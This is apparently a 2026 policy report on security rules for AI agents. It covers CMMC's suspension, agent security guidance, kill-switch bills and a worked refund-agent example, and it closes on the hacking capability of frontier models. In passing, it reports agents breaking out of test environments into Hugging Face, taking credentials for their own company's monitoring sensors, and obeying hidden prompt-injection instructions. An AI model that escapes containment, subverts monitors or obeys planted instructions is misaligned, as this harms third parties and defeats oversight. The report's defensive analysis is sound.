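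GAO had warned about capacity in March 2026. The department replied that it could waive the requirement if necessary, and GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would defeat the programme's purpose. GAO also found that the standard was out of date, because CMMC assessors test companies against a 2020 version of the 110 requirements, which the standards agency NIST replaced in May 2024. Retraining assessors for a new version could take up to a year after the department adopts it.

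### What the money buys

When the department redesigned the programme in 2021, it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* from PreVeil, which sells compliance software, puts an outside assessment at $30,000 to $50,000. At that price, assessing 80,000 companies every three years would cost $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion a year.

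DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports a much larger estimate from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, who said the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the money would go on installing and documenting the controls rather than on assessors. Contractors had been required to have those controls since 2016, so much of the cost attributed to checking would be the cost of complying with existing requirements.

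Complaints about the paperwork are more justified. The Cyber AB itself found that many of the documents it had to write did little for security. It benefited most from multi-factor authentication, least privilege, logs with automated responses, and prompt updates. A baseline for agents could be about as short as that list, and an assessor could check most of it by looking at settings instead of reading policies.

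### The July 2026 suspension

On 13 July 2026, Davies suspended the outside assessments and all later phases, and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. She told reporters that the numbers didn't work, citing more than 100,000 companies and only about 100 assessors (firms, not individuals). A companion memo directed officials to remove the outside-assessment requirements from new solicitations and, over time, from existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026).

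The 110 requirements still apply. For now, the department is relying on self-assessments and what the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) calls "select government-led assessments". It has largely returned to the method that its inspector general found inadequate in 2019.

More than 1,100 organisations and groups answered the department's request for comments. Davies said in September that over half of them supported the pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. But Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*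 (2026).

MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to an industry survey either had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one despite the pause. A company that has already paid for most of the preparation has good reason to finish. However, people who answer a survey about CMMC are probably more committed to it than the average supplier.

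The suspension exposes a weakness in using contracts to enforce security. The department wanted secure suppliers, but it also wanted to buy quickly from as many companies as possible. Michael Duffey, the official in charge of buying weapons, defended the pause by saying it would keep companies in the market "at a time when we need them most". A separate regulator would also have faced political pressure, but it wouldn't have lost suppliers of its own by enforcing the rule. Lawmakers who rely on procurement clauses to control AI agents should expect the same conflict, especially when an agency badly wants the agent.

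### Suing over false claims

The main deterrent against dishonest self-assessment is now the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly made false statements to get paid. Employees who sue on the government's behalf can receive a share of the money.

In March 2025, for example, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later told the company that its score was −142. The company took almost a year to correct the record, and by then it had received a subpoena. The case shows how far a self-assessment can be from the truth. It also shows that an outside assessment can make it hard for a company to claim that it didn't know its real score.

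Such cases are rare. Pacific CMMC Intelligence's *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a trade newsletter, puts the government's recoveries in cyber security cases at $52 million in the previous fiscal year. Even if defence contractors had paid all of it, the average would be about $650 for each of the 80,000 that needed certificates, while an assessment costs at least $30,000. A cynical company could therefore reasonably decide to take the risk.

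Lawyers expect the threat of lawsuits to grow during the pause. Law360's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* notes that many small suppliers are reportedly still far from full compliance, and they will sign statements that no outsider has checked. The contract rule in Federal Register (2025) also calls for "affirmations of continuous compliance", so a statement can become the basis of a lawsuit if the company knows its systems have since fallen below the standard.

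Random inspections would strengthen the deterrent without requiring many assessors. Inspecting 2% of the 80,000 contractors each year would take 1,600 inspections, not far above the recent pace of certification. A company would have about a 6% chance of being inspected over three years, so the penalty for a false statement would have to be much larger than the savings from making it. The government-led assessments that continue during the pause could serve this purpose if the department chose companies at random, though it would also be sensible to inspect the riskiest ones more often.

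The False Claims Act is of limited use for AI agents because it applies only to false claims for government money, which the invoice firm has probably never made. New York's financial regulator can punish a false certificate even when no public money is involved.

### One day in three years

An assessor sees a system as it is during the assessment, but a Cyber Essentials certificate lasts a year and a CMMC certificate lasts three. Chris Golden, a board member of the CMMC accreditation body, worried about this even for ordinary companies. In PubK's *CMMC Official Backs Light-touch Option for Continuous Monitoring of Defense Contractors’ Cybersecurity*, he says a company's leadership and operations could change completely in three years, which would make the original assessment meaningless.

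An agent's access can change substantially within a month of an assessment. Suppose a firm passes on a Monday, when its agent can read invoices and draft payments. On Wednesday, someone connects the agent to the payroll system to answer a question about overtime. A week later, the agent's supplier adds a web browsing tool and switches it on for every customer. The agent can now read salaries and send data to any website, but the firm's certificate is still valid. If the agent's tools or permissions changed once a week, it would go through more than 150 configurations during a three-year certificate, of which the assessor would have seen one.

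The model behind a connection may also change, as it did with the UK AI Security Institute's open connection. Anthropic's test environments were even harder to assess, because staff and contractors kept setting up new exercises, and an assessor who checked one would have learned little about the next.

Assessors can partly address this by examining how a company controls changes as well as its current settings. The Cyber AB says that a company must request a new assessment after any significant change to its own systems. That works for a company that moves to a new cloud provider every few years. But if every new tool for an agent counted as significant, the company would need constant reassessment, and if no new tool counted, the rule would not cover the payroll connection.

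### Evidence that a machine collects

Davies similarly calls CMMC compliance a "point-in-time check" and wants security to be continuous. The usual proposal is to have software collect the evidence. The software can read a firewall's settings or list an account's permissions every hour, at almost no extra cost, and raise an alarm when something changes. This suits agents well because their tools and permissions are normally in a configuration that another program can read.

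The US government already does this on a large scale for its own networks. Its cyber security agency, CISA, runs the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which gathers data from civilian agencies into shared dashboards. A 2022 directive required those agencies to search their networks automatically for devices every seven days, scan for vulnerabilities every 14 days, and send the results to the programme within 72 hours. In the private sector, companies such as Vanta and Drata, which each have thousands of customers, sell software that continually tests the settings of a customer's cloud accounts.

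These systems mainly deal with devices, accounts and settings. No regulator yet seems to receive a running record of agents' permissions across thousands of companies. TechRepublic's *CMMC Assessment Pause Leaves Defense Contractors Facing a New Risk* recommends that contractors keep one audit trail and apply the same access rules for people and agents. This is technically feasible for a company that controls its own agents, but harder when the agent belongs to a supplier that changes its tools without asking.

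Better software also won't entirely remove the need for human judgment about automated evidence. A program can show that the invoice agent has access to payroll, but someone has to decide whether it should. The Cyber AB finds that although software can generate much of the evidence, its weekly log reviews and quarterly access reviews still take significant human effort. The software that collects the evidence is also an attractive target, because it can read settings throughout a company. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's own monitoring tool.

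A workable rule for a small firm might combine the two methods. The firm would keep a short list of what its agent may use. After every change, software outside the agent's control would compare the agent's actual permissions with that list and suspend any that weren't on it. The yearly assessor could then give the agent a forbidden permission, such as access to payroll, and measure how long the software took to suspend it, instead of checking the agent's permissions on the day of the assessment.

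## The agent security rules drafted in 2026

Most of the security rules that governments wrote specifically for AI agents in 2026 are advice. Several American bills would make part of that advice compulsory, but mainly for federal suppliers and the largest developers. The firm with the invoice agent could still ignore nearly all of it.

### Advice from security agencies

The five-country guide on agents is the most comprehensive of these texts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published it on 1 May 2026, ten weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. It lists more than 100 practices, and a legislature could adopt some of them almost word for word. Under the guide, each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, so that no two agents share a login. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are actually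 running, and refuse access to any that aren't registered. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges.

Other practices would make poor law. For example, the guide recommends giving each agent a trust score and lowering it when the agent behaves oddly, but an inspector would have no way to decide which score was too low. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that tests of agent security are still evolving and that small changes in wording can alter the results. Nobody has to follow the guide, but a regulator could still treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done, as the ICO did with older guidance when it fined Capita.

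Australia has also added controls to its Information Security Manual, a government catalogue of recommended security measures. At the end of 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) added controls on permissions for AI applications, including limits on their access to sensitive data. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that applications use short-lived credentials, that no two applications share a credential, and that no credential work in both testing and live systems. These August controls, which would have ruled out the shared login at OpenAI, cover ordinary software as well as AI, so nobody has to decide whether a program counts as an agent.

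Another Australian guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use credentials and networks, or in which the tester has weakened the model's safeguards. It recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown and warns against relying only on instructions to the model. It doesn't address agents in everyday use, which the May guide covers.

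Only Australian government bodies face a binding instruction. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that an advisory on advanced AI, issued under the country's protective security framework, is mandatory for them. Britain has taken a voluntary approach with frontier developers. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements", although the practices it develops with industry could later inform formal standards.

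In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is doing much of the drafting. In August 2025 it proposed a set of control overlays for AI, each of which adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. Two of the five overlays concern agents, one for a single agent and the other for several working together. In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure agents, and a month later it began a wider programme of agent standards.

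Companies can ignore this NIST work unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. That could change quickly, because the Pentagon has already made NIST requirements mandatory through its CMMC programme, which includes 110 of them. A security baseline for agents could copy its clauses from the overlays.

### Three proposals in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to such a baseline. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in September 2026. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), NIST would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time, and denying or revoking their access at any moment.

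NIST would have a year after enactment to finish the standards. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that they would also cover tamper-proof logs and would be voluntary for most organisations. In federal purchasing, however, agencies and companies bidding for new contracts would have to meet them.

The planned standards would therefore cover logs and partly cover least privilege, since an organisation that can revoke an agent's access can also narrow it. The sponsors' summary does not mention egress control, which would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. NIST could still include egress control under monitoring for data theft or under limits on an agent's actions. The emphasis on inventories suits a company that doesn't know which agents its staff have installed, but that was not OpenAI's problem in July, since it knew which test it was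 running.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a narrower scope and much stronger penalties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. But its text carries a drafting date of 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced anything, so the breach can't have been the original reason for the bill, though it helped to publicise it.

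The bill uses a proxy threshold to determine which AI systems its operational duty covers. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's operations, suspend risky accounts and shut the whole system down. A company without that ability could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could face up to $20 million a day.

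A House bill would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The thresholds in California's law are much higher, at 50 casualties or $1 billion. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that the bill would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

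In the July breach, the duty to have a working switch would have mattered more than the government's power to order its use. OpenAI took more than five hours after an alert on 19 July to begin stopping the test runs, and a tested switch should shorten such delays. A government order would have come too late, because the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI began the investigation that traced it.

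The bill might not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage, because the revenue test refers to income from the covered systems and the prototype had no customers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US cyber security agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count. Those rules would need to include unreleased models used in tests.

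A shutdown can also harm customers who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call, Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. An invoice agent that depended on one of these models would have stopped working. The bill's graduated responses, such as slowing a model or closing particular accounts, would reduce this harm if the company could apply them selectively.

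The third proposal would add explicit containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced leaves them largely to outside assessors and officials. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told a Washington think tank in August that he wanted "explicit containment prescription guidelines" in the bill, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. He hoped for a committee session on the bill in September and was still asking for advice on how to write the rules. His remarks left open whether the law would name particular barriers or only require that agents stay contained. Inspectors could more easily check a rule that names barriers, but OpenAI would have met one that required only a sandbox.

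| Text | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-country guide | Anyone who builds, supplies or runs agents | Advice |
| Australian controls and testing guide | Organisations that choose to adopt them | Advice |
| Australian advisory on advanced AI | Government entities | Mandatory |
| NIST's agent work | Any organisation | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
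| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and bidders for new contracts; others voluntarily | A bill introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers | A bill that PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists as in committee |
| Containment rules for the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | A suggested change to a bill that has not passed |

Like the FRONTIER Act, the two other bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

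### Who supports these rules, and who objects

EFF wants Congress to legislate on failures that have already happened. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues would close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". Their proposal focuses on developers and deployers who run tests or tasks likely to cause harm. Because it depends on how risky the activity is, it is narrower than a baseline for everyone with an agent. It would clearly cover a hacking test but might not cover the invoice agent.

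In their November framework, McKinney and Python make the same case about the year's other breaches and list an Australian healthcare website among the victims. The framework is a campaign group's proposal and has no legal force.

Lawmakers can check a draft clause against a known failure by asking whether the clause would have stopped the agents. They can't do this for a danger nobody has seen. But a law written only from past incidents may miss new kinds of failure. The package service at OpenAI became a message board because hundreds of agents shared it, and few people would have thought to prohibit that a year earlier.

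EFF was interested in basic security before the breach. In June, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026) urged Congress to invest in prompt software updates, accurate inventories and the removal of unmaintained systems. Guariglia wanted to shorten the "patch gap", the time between a security fix's release and its installation. Much of this advice protects agents' potential victims rather than restraining the agents, and it involves public spending more than new duties on companies.

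OpenAI also wants a wide rule, with duties for everyone from developers to users. This is sensible security advice, and it also suits OpenAI, which would otherwise be one of the few companies with new duties. If lawmakers share responsibility this widely, they need to make sure the developer keeps the duties only it can perform, such as isolating its own tests.

The security companies behind the Stop Rogue AI Act have a more direct interest. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and Infoblox, which sells tools for managing them. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting agent-discovery methods that build on the internet's domain name system. These companies know what is technically feasible, but a standard that resembles their products would bring them customers. NIST could limit this advantage by requiring a result, such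 as a current list of agents, and accepting any tool that produces it.

Opponents of new rules worry about their cost. Axios reports that US officials pressed other G20 members to take a hands-off approach and avoid rules that could hinder profits. Small firms have reason to worry if an agent law brings outside assessments on the scale of CMMC, but less reason if it only requires them to change a few settings. GoDaddy, which has many small customers, supports the Stop Rogue AI Act partly because it expects the standards to keep agents accessible to businesses of every size.

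*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes a national scale of hazard levels for AI models, with stricter safeguards at each level and independent examiners inside the companies. It compares this with the way the United States handles nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Supporters could fairly worry that an inventory of office agents would let Congress claim to have dealt with AI while leaving the worst risks alone. The paper also acknowledges that there is currently no agreed way to tell when a model becomes dangerous, so its hazard scale would take longer to write than a rule on logins.

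The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports both approaches, backing the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress has also considered making developers liable for what their agents do. At a hearing on 30 September, senators asked how liability could apply (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Liability would give companies a reason to be careful without prescribing any controls, but a victim would first have to find out which agent caused the damage.

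### A refund agent under four clauses

An invented example shows what an enforceable baseline might look like. An online clothing shop with 60 employees uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, pays the refund and sends a reply. The shop rents the agent from a software platform, which pays a developer for the model. The shop lets the agent pay refunds to a new card because customers sometimes change banks.

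The five-country guide contains a similar scenario. An organisation adds an outside scheduling tool to its customer support agent and gives the tool broad access. An attacker takes over the tool. The support agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves from the support agent to the billing and refund agents. The clauses below would limit the damage at several points.

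| Control and clause | Evidence | A test that could fail | Compliance on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Least privilege.** Each agent must have its own login, valid for at most one hour and only for approved operations. The payment system must check every request and enforce a spending cap that the agent cannot change. | The payment provider's settings; start and end times for each login | Ask for a refund above the cap, then use a login that has expired. The payment system should refuse both. | The approved operations are "all customer service tasks", or the cap appears only in the agent's instructions. |
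| **Egress control.** The agent may reach only approved destinations, whether directly or through another service. A barrier outside its control must block the rest. | The barrier's current settings, with a reason for each destination | Request an unapproved but harmless web page, first directly and then through every service the agent can use. | The list approves a whole cloud storage company, where a fraudster can also rent space. |
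| **Tamper-resistant log.** A store that the agent cannot alter must record each action and the permission used. An urgent alert must stop the agent or reach a named person within 30 minutes. | The store's access settings; 20 refunds from the payment provider, each matched to a log entry | Try to delete an entry with the agent's login. Trigger an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the response. | The log holds only the agent's own account of its actions, or the alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads. |
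| **Access review.** The shop must review all permissions at least every 90 days and whenever the model, tools or task change. It must remove any that nobody can justify. | Dated reviews that show which permissions the shop removed | Compare the agent's live permissions with the last review, and look for any that it has not used since. | A manager approves the whole list with one click each quarter. |

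Much of the evidence comes from outside the shop or from live settings, so it is harder to fake than a written policy. But if the inspector chose the 20 refunds from the agent's own log, the sample couldn't include a refund missing from that log.

A shop of this size can meet the alert clause by having the agent stop automatically. This is much cheaper than paying someone to respond to alerts overnight, and customers can wait until morning for a refund. The clause also allows a person to respond instead, because a hospital could not safely stop every agent automatically.

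Email needs a narrower rule than the network list, because the agent has to write to customers and the shop can't approve every customer's address in advance. The shop could instead set its mail system to accept only the address on the order the agent is handling. A hidden instruction could still make the agent send that customer a strange reply, but the mail system would block any attempt to email the customer list to an outsider.

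### What one bad day would cost

Suppose the agent normally pays 300 refunds a day at an average of €50, or €15,000 in total. The shop sets a daily cap of €18,000. An attacker then starts collecting false refunds of €150 each, one every minute, which comes to €9,000 an hour. The most the attacker can take is:

*maximum loss = the smaller of the unused cap and (refunds per hour × value of each refund × hours of access)*

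The next table shows the maximum loss over 24 hours if honest refunds have not yet used any of the cap. It assumes that the attack continues all day unless one of the controls stops it.

| Protection | Attacker steals a login | Attacker steers the agent with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | €216,000 | €216,000 |
| One-hour logins | €9,000 | €216,000 |
| Daily cap | €18,000 | €18,000 |
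| Both | €9,000 | €18,000 |

Short-lived logins help greatly against theft because the stolen copy soon stops working, but they do nothing against a steered agent, which keeps receiving new logins as part of its normal work. The cap limits both attacks. An automatic stop after 30 minutes would reduce either loss to €4,500 if the alarm detected the pattern.

The wording of the cap can weaken it. If the cap resets at midnight, an attacker can start at 23:40, when honest customers have used €15,000 of it. The attacker takes the remaining €3,000 by midnight and another €18,000 by 02:00, for a total of €21,000. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent this, because the previous day's refunds would still count.

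The shop also needs to be able to change the cap. After Christmas, legitimate refunds might triple to €45,000 a day, and a manager might raise the cap to €54,000. If nobody lowers it in January, the possible daily loss stays at three times its usual level. An expiry date on the increase would be better than waiting for the next access review.

The cap does not stop slow theft. Five false refunds of €50 a day would stay well below the limit but cost €22,500 over 90 days, more than the worst single day under the cap. To catch them, the shop would have to compare a sample of refunds with the returned clothes. The cap also does not protect customers' personal data, for which the shop depends on the other controls.

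### Why inspectors would struggle

An inspector can test the refund agent only if someone knows it exists. An employee might install another agent in a web browser, or a supplier might add one to software the shop already uses. Gottheimer's office claims that most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents they have. The claim is plausible, but the announcement cites no survey or count to support it.

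A registry works well if other systems refuse any login that isn't on it. It fails when an employee gives an agent their own password, because the agent then looks like the employee. The shop could search its network records for connections to AI providers and compare them with the registry. It could also require a physical key for sensitive logins, so that an agent with an employee's password couldn't log in by itself. Even then, the agent could act through a session the employee had already opened.

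Responsibility is also hard to assign, because three companies share control of the refund agent. The developer controls the model, the platform controls the login system and most of the logs, and the shop decides how much the agent may spend. The five-country guide recommends that organisations define legal accountability in their policies, but a small shop can't rewrite a large platform's contract. A law could give each duty to the company that controls the relevant setting. The platform would have to offer short-lived logins and a spending cap, and the shop would have to set the cap at a reasonable amount.

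This division leaves gaps where one company's change affects another's duty. If the platform switches to a new model, the shop should review the agent's permissions, but it may not know about the change. The platform would have to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available during the review. If the change fixes an urgent security flaw, though, waiting for thousands of customers to finish their reviews would be dangerous. A sensible exception would let the platform install the fix at once while temporarily lowering every agent's spending cap.

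Hidden instructions are hard to test for because an attacker can keep changing the wording. Suppose one type of message fools the refund agent 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An inspector who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. A fraudster who tries it 500 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe filters and other checks on an agent's inputs as only a partial remedy.

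If a law only required companies to prevent prompt injection, they could therefore not be confident that they complied. A more reliable approach is for an inspector to assume that the agent will sometimes obey a malicious message, and test what happens when it does. For example, the inspector can check whether the payment system refuses a refund above the cap, and the result doesn't depend on the wording that fooled the agent.

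The logs also create a privacy problem because they can contain a great deal of personal information. A customer might explain that a dress no longer fits after surgery, and the agent's log would then hold health data. In comments to NIST, the International Center for Law & Economics points out that US law on stored communications fits such records poorly, because the same data can count as the content of a message under one provision and as technical data under another. The person whose privacy is at stake may also have no relationship with the company running the agent. The centre favours limits based on what a company uses the data for.

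The shop could keep a permanent log of each refund's time, amount, order number and permission used, and store the customer's message separately for 30 days before deleting it. An inspector could then check most refunds without reading anyone's messages. But investigators need the original message to find a hidden instruction, and Anthropic discovered one of its incidents seven months after it happened. A 30-day limit would have destroyed that evidence, so the shop would need to preserve messages whenever it received an alert or complaint about a possible problem.

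Finally, there are far more deployers than frontier developers. Guariglia counted five American companies at the frontier in June, while Britain alone has about 1.4 million private employers. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of those employers run agents and that a regulator has 100 inspectors, who each complete 40 inspections a year. The regulator would inspect 4,000 of the 140,000 firms a year, or each firm about once in 35 years. It could instead station 20 inspectors at each of five frontier developers.

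The regulator could do better by starting with the platforms. If 50 platforms supplied most of the agents, inspectors could test each platform every month and still have 3,400 inspections left for deployers. These tests would find a faulty login system or log before it affected thousands of shops, but they couldn't show whether each shop had chosen a sensible cap. They would also miss firms that build their own agents. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may have no outside supplier to tell the regulator about its agent.

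## Claude Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro: dangers that remain when the rules are kept

The clauses for the refund agent limit the damage a company's own software can do to the company and its customers. They don't limit what a model can teach its user, and they do little to stop someone who runs an agent to cause harm. Two models from 2026 show how large these gaps are. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download.

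### What Anthropic measured

Mythos Preview can find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the models tried to exploit known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash at each on a five-step scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

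To search for zero-days, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. Each agent started from a different file, and a final agent checked whether the reported bugs were real and interesting. The search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to look for ways to take over a system remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

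The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and considered it a step up from earlier frontier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which OODA Loop reposted.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners with access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It released the next generation as one model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, which blocks high-risk work in biology and hacking, and Mythos 5, which lifts the relevant safeguards and is available only to Anthropic's trusted partners.

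### An inspector would have found nothing wrong

The container used in the search for zero-days was cut off from the internet and from other systems, so it would have passed the egress control check on the refund agent's checklist. If the logins, logs and access reviews were also in order, Anthropic would have passed every check, and the model would still have produced the same exploits.

Anthropic held Claude Mythos back because of its test results. A rule about permissions or logs does not require anyone to run such tests or give them a reason to act on the results.

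Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is a good argument for a duty to test models, but a weaker one for relying on capability thresholds written in advance. The company measured an alarming hacking ability and then used its judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of capability thresholds and precautions. Anthropic states in the model's system card, a published account of its abilities and risks, that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. The card gives conclusions under the policy on chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but has no separate heading for hacking.

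### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In *New AI Executive Order*, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) link the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit flaws at scale. They add that the administration had withdrawn an earlier version weeks before, when technology leaders were already at the White House for the signing.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets a trigger based directly on capability, without using compute or revenue as a proxy. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. On that timetable, officials would have had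 Mythos Preview before Apple or Microsoft did.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or pre-release approval. A developer that declines faces no penalty under it. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders can't tell which models a developer ought to have submitted. The access period runs up to a planned release, so a research prototype like OpenAI's might not be submitted.

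The order also directs agencies to strengthen federal network defences and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. These measures are closer to a baseline, since they are useful whichever model an attacker has.

Export controls followed ten days after the order and led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

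If Anthropic's account is right, the government acted on capability without a published test, so the company couldn't have known in advance what standard it had to meet. A rule that logins expire after an hour avoids this problem because anyone can read it and comply.

### Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing

Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets out the process. Its Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes duties for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

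A covered developer would publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

Anthropic's options for enforcement include letting an agency fine a developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent overreach, the law could let the agency act only on specific violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, or require it to go to court first.

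This would fill the gap that Mythos Preview exposed. Unlike any operational baseline, it would legally require developers to test for hacking ability and would let an agency stop a reckless public release.

The proposal is much weaker on the incidents of the following months. It copies California's narrow definition of a reportable loss of control, under which neither the Hugging Face breach nor Anthropic's own four break-ins would clearly have qualified. It also sets a security duty for outside testers who get models with reduced safeguards, which would presumably have covered Irregular. But that duty is mostly about keeping unauthorized people from getting a powerful model, so a tester could take it seriously and still not check whether a practice network was connected to the internet.

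It would also take time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's parallel proposal because most of what it needed, including measurement methods and assessors, did not exist yet. Anthropic concedes that mature independent evaluation doesn't exist either. A legislature could require spending caps and blocks on outbound network access in the meantime.

Anthropic itself wants both kinds of measure. In the second half of its framework, it asks governments to help water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals keep inventories, install updates promptly and take exposed equipment off the internet. Anthropic expects hacking ability to spread well beyond the developers its testing rules would cover.

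### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the person who downloads it

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. It had removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks, while keeping general programming skills. The company told reporters it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

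The filtering had a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Carlini and colleagues' work suggests why it didn't remove more. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a company will struggle to build a model that is excellent at programming but bad at hacking.

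Moonshot's stated aim is also a kind of moving threshold. If a developer may release anything that doesn't extend the frontier, each advance by another developer raises the permitted level of danger.

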